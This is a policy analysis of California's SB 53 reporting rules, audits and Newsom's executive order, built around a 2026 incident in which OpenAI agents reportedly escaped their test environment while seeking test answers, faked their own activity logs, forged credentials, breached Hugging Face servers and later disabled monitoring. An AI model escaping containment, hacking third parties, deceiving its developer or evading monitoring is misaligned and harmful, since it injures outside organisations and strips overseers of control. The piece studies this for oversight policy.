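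One violation for GPT-5.3-Codex and three for the later releases would carry a maximum fine of $4 million. That is 0.8% of $500 million, the revenue at which a company becomes subject to the penalty, and OpenAI's revenue is well above that. The actual fine would probably be lower, because it must reflect the severity of each violation. Omitting a cybersecurity tier that readers could infer from another rating would deserve a small fine, while failing to assess loss of control at all would deserve a much larger one.

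## The Hugging Face intrusion and the limits of incident reporting

Bonta's November lawsuit concerns an event that OpenAI apparently had no duty to report under SB 53. In July 2026, OpenAI models left their internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The intrusion injured nobody, and state officials said it fell below the law's reporting threshold. Legislators had narrowed the reporting rules in September 2025, but their best-known change, on stolen model weights, probably did not affect whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion.

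### The intrusion and the earlier warning signs

OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, so it had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The models were looking for the answers to their test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

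According to OpenAI's technical report, the models reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. It found no sign that the intruder had tampered with the public models on its site.

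The models worked as agents, with many copies carrying out tasks on their own using software tools. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and that 700 joined the attack. Its report drew on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups that OpenAI had allowed to study the incident.

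Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

There had been warning signs for two months. Agents in training runs began leaving each other messages in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the leaders responsible for security did not grasp its significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

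Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that Claude had not broken out of its test environment, according to CalMatters' transcript. An outside evaluator had left the environment connected to the internet by mistake. Meta also reported unauthorized access by its models. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website.

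### What developers must report

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also lets members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself.

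SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

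The amendments of 5 September 2025 limited the first kind to cases of death or injury and removed a duty to report when a model first crossed a danger threshold. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an Assembly committee had added the thresholds in July so that developers would disclose when a model exceeded them and document their response.

Newsom's experts had advised starting with a short list of reportable incidents. There is some reason for this, since an agency that received a report whenever an employee opened the wrong file could miss a serious theft. But most of the categories on SB 53's list exclude near misses, which aviation's reporting systems collect.

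The injury requirement is a particular problem for stolen weights, because the state loses its chance to prepare if it must wait until someone is hurt and investigators have traced the injury to the theft. A thief might keep a model for months before using it, and the developer might never learn that an attacker had used it.

The requirement also undermines the 24-hour rule. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model and announce that they will use it to attack a hospital the next day. The developer knows of an imminent risk to life, but the theft isn't yet a critical safety incident because it hasn't injured anyone. SB 53 would not require the developer to warn the authorities. Other laws might, and most companies would presumably call the police anyway.

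### The three kinds that require harm

The intrusion does not fit the first kind of incident. OpenAI's accounts describe no theft of its model weights and no changes to them. Even if the agents had reached the weights, no death or injury resulted.

The intrusion does not appear to have caused enough harm to fit the second kind, though the models' conduct does fit. The agents arguably carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which count toward a catastrophic risk. But neither company's account suggests harm near the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

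The third kind has a much lower threshold, because one injured person is enough. The Act does not define loss of control, and OpenAI avoided the label. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told legislators in August that he could not give a "categorical legal or policy classification" until the company had finished its investigation. Whether or not the intrusion counts as a loss of control, it does not meet this threshold because it hurt nobody.

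The third kind of incident does not include property damage. If escaped agents had destroyed $900 million of equipment without injuring anyone, the damage would have been too small for the second kind and of the wrong type for the third. If they had disrupted one hospital and injured one patient, OpenAI would have had to report the incident.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, complained at the August hearing that the law left "gaping holes" in what the state would learn about serious cyberattacks. She overstated the threshold for reporting a loss of control, describing it as a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which is the threshold for catastrophic risk. Her complaint still holds for an attack like this one, which harmed a company but no people.

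### Whether the models deceived OpenAI

The fourth kind requires no death, injury or damage, so it is the only one that could plausibly have applied. It has four conditions.

A model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents' use of stolen credentials on Hugging Face's systems doesn't count, because it deceived Hugging Face. But Mission Local reported that agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, and according to OpenAI they forged administrator credentials for software on its internal network. The faked logs are the better evidence, because people rely on logs to see what a model has done. A forged credential deceives a computer, and a court would have to decide whether that is enough.

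For the incident to count under SB 53, the agents must also have used deception to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring. They clearly got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, but they did it mainly by exploiting software flaws, which is closer to breaking a lock than to lying. Bonta would need to show that deception helped the agents escape or that the faked logs helped them avoid detection.

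The third condition concerns evaluations. SB 53 excludes them only in the fourth kind of incident, and only if they are designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* was therefore too broad in reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and KQED noted that OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to leave their environment.

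OpenAI could argue that a model tested on hacking without the usual safeguards can be expected to attack whatever controls it finds. That argument is weaker for the events of May, because the agents exchanged messages and reached the internet during training rather than in an evaluation. However, it is less clear that the agents' conduct in May was deceptive.

The hardest condition to judge is the last, that the behavior must demonstrate a materially increased risk of a catastrophe on the law's scale. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Bonta could use those statements as evidence. OpenAI could reply that the test lacked the safeguards on its public products, and that in later experiments with the normal ChatGPT setup, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI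 applied that setup only after the incident, and the law also covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models.

The case that OpenAI had to report the intrusion is therefore reasonable but not conclusive. State officials have not explained publicly why they rejected it. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Bauer-Kahan then listed the thresholds as a model's size, a developer's spending, 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage. Neither of them mentioned deception. The hearing's background paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also described reportable incidents only as those that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

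Snow also spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. The office may have considered the faked logs since then, but it hasn't announced a new conclusion. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the rule on deception.

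A later disclosure may fit that rule better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If the agents did this during ordinary work, OpenAI could not rely on the exclusion for evaluations. Its duty to report the behavior would then depend on whether the agents used deception and how much they increased the risk of a catastrophe.

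The Anthropic cases are easier to classify. Claude entered other organizations' systems through an internet connection that people had left open, and Anthropic did not describe any deception of its staff. At least one of the models involved was not a frontier model, so the reporting duty would not have covered it in any case.

### Whether an earlier text would have required a report

The September amendments' change to the rule on model weights does not explain the state's conclusion, because OpenAI's accounts do not describe any unauthorized access to the weights. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI described that cluster as supporting the virtual computers on which agents ran. If the agents could also reach model weights there, the July draft might have applied.

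The loss of the duty to report when a model first crosses a danger threshold is more relevant. The research model had exploited previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems, which resembles the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI might have concluded that the model had crossed that threshold, and OpenAI (2026) promised to review the incident under the framework. But the report would have covered the model's abilities rather than the intrusion, and OpenAI would have had to assess the model first. If it had done so only after the attack, the report would have come too late to warn anyone.

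Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he is probably right. The bill would have required a developer to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through, among other things, a critical failure of technical controls or a model acting on its own without a user's request. Both descriptions fit the intrusion. OpenAI's best objection would have been that the intrusion revealed an existing danger and did not increase it, but that would be hard to argue about agents that were loose on the internet for several days.

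New York's original bill of June 2025 required only evidence of an increased risk, so this objection would have been even weaker under it. Hochul's rewrite replaced that test with California's list.

| Text | Provision that fits best | Would OpenAI have had to report? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as passed | Deception of the developer | Arguably, but the state says no |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | First crossing of a danger threshold | Only if OpenAI found that the model had crossed one |
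| SB 1047 | Autonomous behavior; failure of technical controls | Probably |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Autonomous behavior; failure of technical controls | Probably |
| RAISE Act as amended | Deception of the developer | No, because the law was not yet in force |

SB 53 would have clearly covered the intrusion only if it had kept SB 1047's approach to near misses. Legislators dropped that approach when they wrote SB 53, and the July draft restored only part of it.

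### What a report would have changed

A mandatory report of the intrusion itself would have given the state very little information that it didn't get anyway. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, SB 53's deadline would have been 4 August. Even a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public announcement.

An SB 53 report can also be very short. The developer has to give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it in a short and plain statement, and say whether it involved internal use of the model. OpenAI published far more than that. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would have produced.

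Reporting might have helped more if it had started with the warning signs. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that someone had taken over software on its research network and took the affected system offline. If a law had treated this as an incident and set a 72-hour deadline, the state would have heard by 8 July, three days before the agents compromised Hugging Face. If a law had required a report within 15 days of what the internal team saw in late May, the state would have received it about a month before the attack.

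This assumes that the company "discovered" the incident when an employee first saw it. OpenAI could argue that it discovered nothing until its leaders understood what the agents were doing. The argument also overstates the state's power. The Office of Emergency Services could have asked questions, but SB 53 does not let it stop a test or order better safeguards. In May and June, it could not have warned Hugging Face specifically, because nobody knew which company the agents would attack.

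A weakness of voluntary disclosure is that the company chooses the limits. OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood Research to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it knew of irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that their report was good but contained little about OpenAI's "organizational failures". SB 53's short report wouldn't have covered those failures either. Investigating them would take an auditor or an official with a right to see documents.

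Voluntary disclosure also depends on companies wanting to disclose. As KQED pointed out in July, other developers' silence did not prove that they had no escapes to report. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, so it might not otherwise have found its three cases.

### The state's response and Wiener's regret

Snow told legislators that the state had learned of the incidents through voluntary disclosure. His office had since briefed AI developers on SB 53's reporting rules and was writing procedures for handling extreme cases. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had come through the state's portal, he replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number. He said the office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators to change them if needed.

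Newsom's office was less receptive to criticism of the veto. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the governor had signed SB 53 to deal with frontier AI and that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the annual review that SB 53 requires concerns only which models and developers the law covers, not which incidents they must report.

Wiener's emphasis changed over the summer. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was strong and that he had worked hard to write a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. By September he was calling the loss of SB 1047 a mistake. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he said of people who had dismissed such risks as science fiction. The two positions are compatible because SB 53 could be the best law available in 2025 and still be weaker than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. Wiener was also running for Congress,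 which gave him a reason to draw attention to his record.

The intrusion supports his view of the risk, because his critics had called autonomous attacks hypothetical. It is weaker evidence that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The bill would have required safeguards, shutdown capability and annual audits, any of which might have made OpenAI more careful. But OpenAI had already tested its isolation controls, and the agents defeated them using flaws nobody knew about. An auditor might have been more likely to notice that OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning did not cover these evaluations. OpenAI estimated that its August version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

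Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight California members of Congress who had written to Newsom against SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate the kind of training that had led to the incident. In early September, Wiener joined legislators from New York and Illinois in asking AI companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Companies could adopt a pact faster than Congress could pass a law, but the state could not fine them for ignoring it.

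### OpenAI's proposed amendments

On 21 August, near the end of the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, and to guard throughout development against models getting around internal security controls. According to The Next Web, it proposed defining the serious incidents developers should look for narrowly, as behavior that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data.

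This would fill a gap, though not quite the one the request suggests. SB 53's reporting rules already apply to unreleased frontier models, and developers must report whether an incident involved internal use. The intrusion fell outside the rules mainly because it injured nobody, not because OpenAI hadn't released the model. A definition based on stolen data would solve that problem if legislators also used it to decide which incidents developers must report.

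OpenAI's definition would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably cover Anthropic's three cases too, depending on what information Claude could reach. It fits other incidents less well:

- When agents took over software on OpenAI's own network in June and July, they had not yet breached a third party. The word "could" might cover this, but a company could dispute it.
- Agents that disable their developer's monitoring threaten no third party's data directly.
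- Agents that hijack a website might disrupt it without compromising anything confidential.

The definition therefore covers the incident that embarrassed OpenAI but might exclude earlier events that could have warned the company. A broader definition would include any unauthorized escape from a test environment. That might produce many trivial reports, since models under test often look for shortcuts, but legislators could limit it to escapes in which a model reaches the internet or gains administrator access.

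On 3 August, eighteen days before OpenAI made its request, Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for mandatory disclosure of such attacks. Calvin welcomed OpenAI's request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers. But OpenAI had backed SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, and Calvin found it "a little funny" that the company called itself a supporter of the law, given how it had behaved while the bill was before the Legislature.

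Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested a more cynical motive: OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. A Google DeepMind employee he interviewed disagreed, calling the escapes a wake-up call for the industry. OpenAI had already paused some training to improve its own security, and it may also have wanted its competitors to bear the same monitoring costs.

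These motives don't make the proposal bad, but they are a reason to examine the definition closely, because a company that helps write a reporting rule can leave out the events it least wants to report. OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models during training if the amendments failed, but by 26 August it was requiring such monitoring for its most capable models whenever they used tools in training or tests.

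### The attorney general's investigation

Bonta could investigate without a reportable incident. He opened an inquiry after the attack (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, NPR). At the start of October, he revealed that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, as part of a broader investigation into the cybersecurity risks of its models (*Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, Law360). A subpoena can cover the internal records that OpenAI kept outside METR and Redwood Research's inquiry.

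In the resulting lawsuit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety while knowingly developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He argues that this conduct is a public nuisance because it endangers critical infrastructure and the public, and he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. Neither claim requires him to prove that the intrusion injured anyone or risked 50 deaths.

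Bonta also has an agreement with OpenAI from its restructuring as a for-profit company. The agreement might have given him another way to demand safety improvements, but the case does not appear to depend on it, because the claims the Associated Press reported are nuisance and deception.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Bonta counters that the full extent of the violations remains unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency".

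Bonta's complaint also used OpenAI's openness against it, citing the company's October disclosure about agents that could disable monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at a rival company might conclude that it should say as little as possible about its own escapes. A broader reporting duty would weaken that incentive, because keeping quiet would then be illegal.

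## Independent audits and new state powers: Illinois and California in 2026

Even a broad reporting duty depends on the company to notice an incident and describe it honestly. An independent auditor could check whether it did. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire one every year from 2030, but legislators removed the clause. In July 2026, Illinois adopted a similar requirement that starts in 2028. California then passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. By November, state officials were recommending mandatory outside testing, along with powers that no version of SB 53 had contained.

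### What an auditor would check

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require. In a safety assessment, an outside evaluator judges whether a model is dangerous and whether the company's precautions are good enough. People often call both "audits", which can make a proposal sound stronger than it is.

The clause dropped from SB 53 provided for a compliance audit. According to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, the auditor could have seen any material reasonably necessary to conduct the audit.

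Suppose Birch, the invented company with $800 million in revenue, has promised that before releasing each new model, it will test whether the model can help with biological weapons. An auditor would ask for the test records, compare their dates with the release date, and interview the people who ran the test and approved the release. If Birch had skipped the test, the auditor would probably find out, whereas the state now depends on an employee to report it. But Birch would pass the audit if it ran the test, got an alarming result, and still released the model with weak filters because its framework allowed this.

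An auditor could also have answered some of the factual questions behind the Midas Project's complaints, such as whether OpenAI had assessed the risk of losing control of GPT-6 Astra. The dispute over the wording of OpenAI's older framework would have been harder to settle, but an auditor might have flagged the unclear wording before OpenAI released a model, as the July 2025 text of SB 53 would have required.

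In June 2026, Anthropic proposed something closer to a safety assessment. Under its plan, an evaluator would read the company's unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would publish a review of how rigorous the report was, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether the company had estimated the overall risk correctly. The evaluator could generally publish any concern, including about the company's conduct during the review, as long as it protected confidential information. METR and Redwood Research had much less freedom when they studied the Hugging Face intrusion.

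### The arguments for and against a mandate

Commercial pressure gives a company a reason to test less than its rivals. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI auditors, argued that mandatory audits reduce this pressure because every competitor must meet the same minimum. It added that the state has little expertise of its own, and that audit records can help a court decide whether a company took reasonable care.

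Audits can also reveal conduct that customers can't see. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of American Airlines, which let other airlines use its booking program in the 1980s. An audit found that the program put American's flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive.

Industry groups have mostly argued that the AI auditing profession isn't ready. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance objected that the profession lacked comprehensive standards, rules for auditors' conduct and sufficient resources. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the field "virtually non-existent" and said auditors should have recognized credentials and face consequences for misconduct.

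This description was fair, but as an argument against a mandate it is partly circular, because few people will train to audit frontier developers while no developer has to hire them. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill on auditors, expected people to take up the work once a market existed.

But demand alone won't produce good standards. Nobody has settled how many hours of attack a model's filters should withstand, or how confident a developer should be that a model can't escape its controls. The lack of standards is a bigger obstacle to safety assessments than to compliance audits, in which the auditor can check whether the company kept its own promises.

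Independence is also difficult when the company chooses and pays its auditor. California has only five known large frontier developers, so an auditor that annoyed one of them could lose a fifth of the market. Anthropic suggested government funding or a shared pool of money, which would keep evaluators from depending on any one developer.

The cost of audits to developers is uncertain, but those with over $500 million in revenue could probably afford it. A $2 million audit, for example, would cost 0.4% of $500 million. California would also have costs. In 2025, its Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on a program to enroll auditors, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

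Developers may worry more about access. TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* pointed out that evaluators need data that companies may be reluctant to share. Each outsider who can see an unreleased model could also leak its secrets, though confidentiality rules and on-site inspection would reduce the risk.

Some developers have become more willing to accept a mandate. In 2024, Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement but thought the industry should first experiment with different designs. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was comparing frontier models to airplanes and wanted qualified third parties to test them for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted the government to block models that did not meet high safety standards. This shift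 makes it harder to argue that audits are unworkable, although a company that already spends heavily on testing would find such a law easier to follow than its competitors would.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois's SB 315 largely copies SB 53 but adds the audits that California dropped. It applies to companies that develop large foundation models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it probably covers the same five companies. Each must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, and SB 315 is the first state law to require such audits. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

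The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the job. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the audit report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law;
- any material departures from the law, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility for compliance and the power to carry it out;
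- the auditor's methods and the information it reviewed;
- the people who took part, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them;
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the reports. The public gets only a high-level summary, which the developer must post on its website. A developer could write a flattering summary, but officials could compare it with the full report.

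Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have standards of this kind, but AI auditors are still developing theirs, so the first few auditors may largely decide what a proper audit involves. Illinois doesn't require auditors to judge whether a developer's framework is strict enough. The table compares Illinois's audits with three proposed versions that have not become law, including the one in the draft federal Great American AI Act.

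| Law or proposal | Frequency | What the outsider examines | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 text | Every year from 2030 | Compliance with the developer's own protocol | Attorney General receives a summary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | Compliance with the law; internal controls | State officials can read the report; the public gets a summary |
| Great American AI Act draft | Every six months | Compliance, and whether the framework and precautions are adequate | A federal center, which publishes combined findings |
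| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Regularly, starting within six months | Quality of the developer's risk report and its estimate of the danger | The public |

Illinois's audits could help California enforce SB 53. A developer will probably use the same framework in both states, so if an Illinois auditor finds that the developer broke a promise in it, the developer may also have broken California law. The audit's public summary could give Attorney General Bonta a reason to investigate, which SB 53 rarely provides.

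### California's two laws on auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets California certify independent verification organizations with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors.

Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that the law does not require anyone to undergo an audit or engage a verification organization as a condition of developing or deploying AI. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework "voluntary". AB 1405 regulates auditors rather than the companies they examine.

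Under an early version of SB 813, if a private body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that the developer was not liable for harm the model caused unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it. This gives careful developers some reason to pay for an audit, but certification doesn't protect a developer who was careless from liability.

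A later version would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of safety standards, one for complying with the law and another for going well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could understand auditing across health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. Legislators dropped the commission and gave the work to the Government Operations Agency.

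By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish its requirements for organizations that want certification. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and stays free of control by the companies it assesses. An organization may charge a developer market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result of the assessment. The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

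Certified organizations have to report to the agency and the Legislature every year on their methods, funding and governance, but they don't have to include what they found at any particular company. The public may therefore never see the results of a developer's voluntary assessment.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register before they offer or carry out audits of compliance with state law, according to the summary in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *AB 1405* (2026). People will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the registry, and the agency can remove offenders or refer them to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules.

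Legislators weakened one of the bill's safeguards. The 2025 version would have made auditors wait a year before taking a job at a company they had audited. The final summary mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favorable report in June and start work at the company in July, although a general rule against conflicts of interest might prohibit a job arranged beforehand.

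The two laws address the trade groups' complaint that nobody knew who was qualified to audit AI. They don't create demand for audits, so for now the main customers may be developers preparing for Illinois's deadline.

### Newsom's executive order

Newsom returned to the subject nine days later, after reports that people had tried to use AI to make biological weapons and that AI agents had hacked other companies. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September, sets three deadlines for the Government Operations Agency:

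- By 16 November 2026, it had to send Newsom recommendations for changing the state's AI safety laws.
- By 1 May 2027, it must publish the requirements for verification organizations under SB 813, eight months earlier than the law demands.
- By 1 December 2027, it must set up the registry under AB 1405, thirteen months early.

Newsom asked the agency to study whether four changes would be technically feasible and effective:

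1. requiring every large frontier developer to let verification organizations work inside its laboratories, where they would carry out periodic audits and evaluations;
2. requiring independent verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
3. requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organization would keep testing;
4. widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, such as those that large developers had recently reported.

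Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, pointed out that the kill switch revived an idea from the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. The order doesn't require a kill switch. A governor can tell state agencies to work faster or study an idea, but only the Legislature can add duties to SB 53.

Auditors who work inside a laboratory could learn of problems much sooner than auditors who visit once a year. An auditor on site might have heard about the agents that reached the internet in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion. But auditors who share an office with a company's staff for years may become reluctant to criticize them. Rotating the auditors would help prevent this.

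The second change would address SB 53's lack of verification. But under the order's wording, a verification organization would also decide whether the standards for the check were adequate. If several organizations competed for business, a developer could choose the one with the easiest standards.

A kill switch would work only on copies of a model that the developer controls, and only after someone noticed a problem. A switch would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach in July, because OpenAI noticed what its models were doing only after they had breached the company.

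The wider definition of an incident would cover the intrusion and so fix the most obvious gap in the reporting rules. The order doesn't mention thefts of model weights that have not yet hurt anyone, and developers would still not have to report them.

California had not certified any verification organizations when Newsom signed the order, and three of the four changes depend on them. Moving up the certification deadline was therefore a practical step, and perhaps the most useful part of the order.

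### The November recommendations

The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Rob Reich of Stanford University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. Newsom named the experts in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026).

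Newsom's office published the recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California, the agency proposed that:

- the state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies;
- companies should undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment;
- companies should report more kinds of safety incident;
- companies should have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
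- the state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Baseline standards would change the design of SB 53, which lets each large developer write its own rules. A vague framework would no longer be enough, and auditors could check a company against the state's minimum as well as its own promises. The proposal also refers to all AI companies, while Newsom had asked about large frontier developers, so legislators would have to decide whether a ten-person start-up needs the same testing as OpenAI.

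Testing during training would also include models that a company never releases, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. SB 53's transparency reports don't cover these models.

The power to order a shutdown goes further than SB 1047, which left developers to decide when to shut a model down. State officials would need good information and a high threshold for using the power, because hospitals and other businesses may rely on the model. Like developers, they would also have difficulty shutting down copies that other people have already downloaded.

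The cap on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest proposal to draft. If the law covered only models that design successors "without human input", a developer could have one employee approve each step and argue that the cap didn't apply. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would instead let officials limit the computing power companies use for automated research, which is easier to measure. According to the state's own summary, California's proposal would give officials a power to set limits, which they might never use, although Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI described it as a ban.

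All of these are proposals, and they would become law only if both houses of the legislature passed one or more bills and the governor signed them. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so this will mostly fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Becerra promised to move quickly and said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety".

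A bill signed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately by declaring it urgent, but that takes a two-thirds vote in each house. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting. SB 53 gives him no power to order audits or shut down a model, so he would have to rely on powers from other laws.

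### The Carnegie report's advice

The Carnegie Endowment released its study of how to carry out SB 53 eight days before the state published its recommendations. Ziosi and colleagues called the law a "critical first step" and advised California to build on it by strengthening the network of organizations that can test models, making sure the government hears about serious incidents, and preparing for recursive self-improvement.

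They also identified more immediate decisions about SB 53, including which companies it should cover and how officials should prioritize incident reports. Prioritizing reports matters more if legislators widen the definition of an incident, because the Office of Emergency Services could then receive many more of them.

The agency's recommendations address the same weaknesses but would introduce binding powers sooner. The Carnegie study gives more weight to uncertainty and argues that evidence and a capable network of evaluators would lead to better rules. Starting there has a practical advantage, because a testing mandate would achieve little if nobody could do the tests well. But California has had mandatory audits on its agenda since 2024, and waiting for the field to mature has not produced many auditors. A mandate with a fixed starting date, as in Illinois, gives companies and auditors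 time to prepare and makes clear that they must.

Three people who worked on the study have since joined organizations with a stake in the law. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead Newsom's 2025 expert group, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the study's advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. Carnegie disclosed these moves and said all three had finished their work on the study beforehand. Their experience probably made the advice more practical, but Cuéllar was partly assessing an approach he had helped design.

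### Reactions from industry and skeptics

Most early reactions to the November recommendations were favorable, but Newsom's office collected many of them for *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), a page of endorsements, so they are a poor guide to how much opposition a bill would face. Reich, one of the advisers, said that a developer's staff cafeteria gets more oversight than its AI models. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, who had defended SB 53 as a first step, urged Newsom and legislators to act now.

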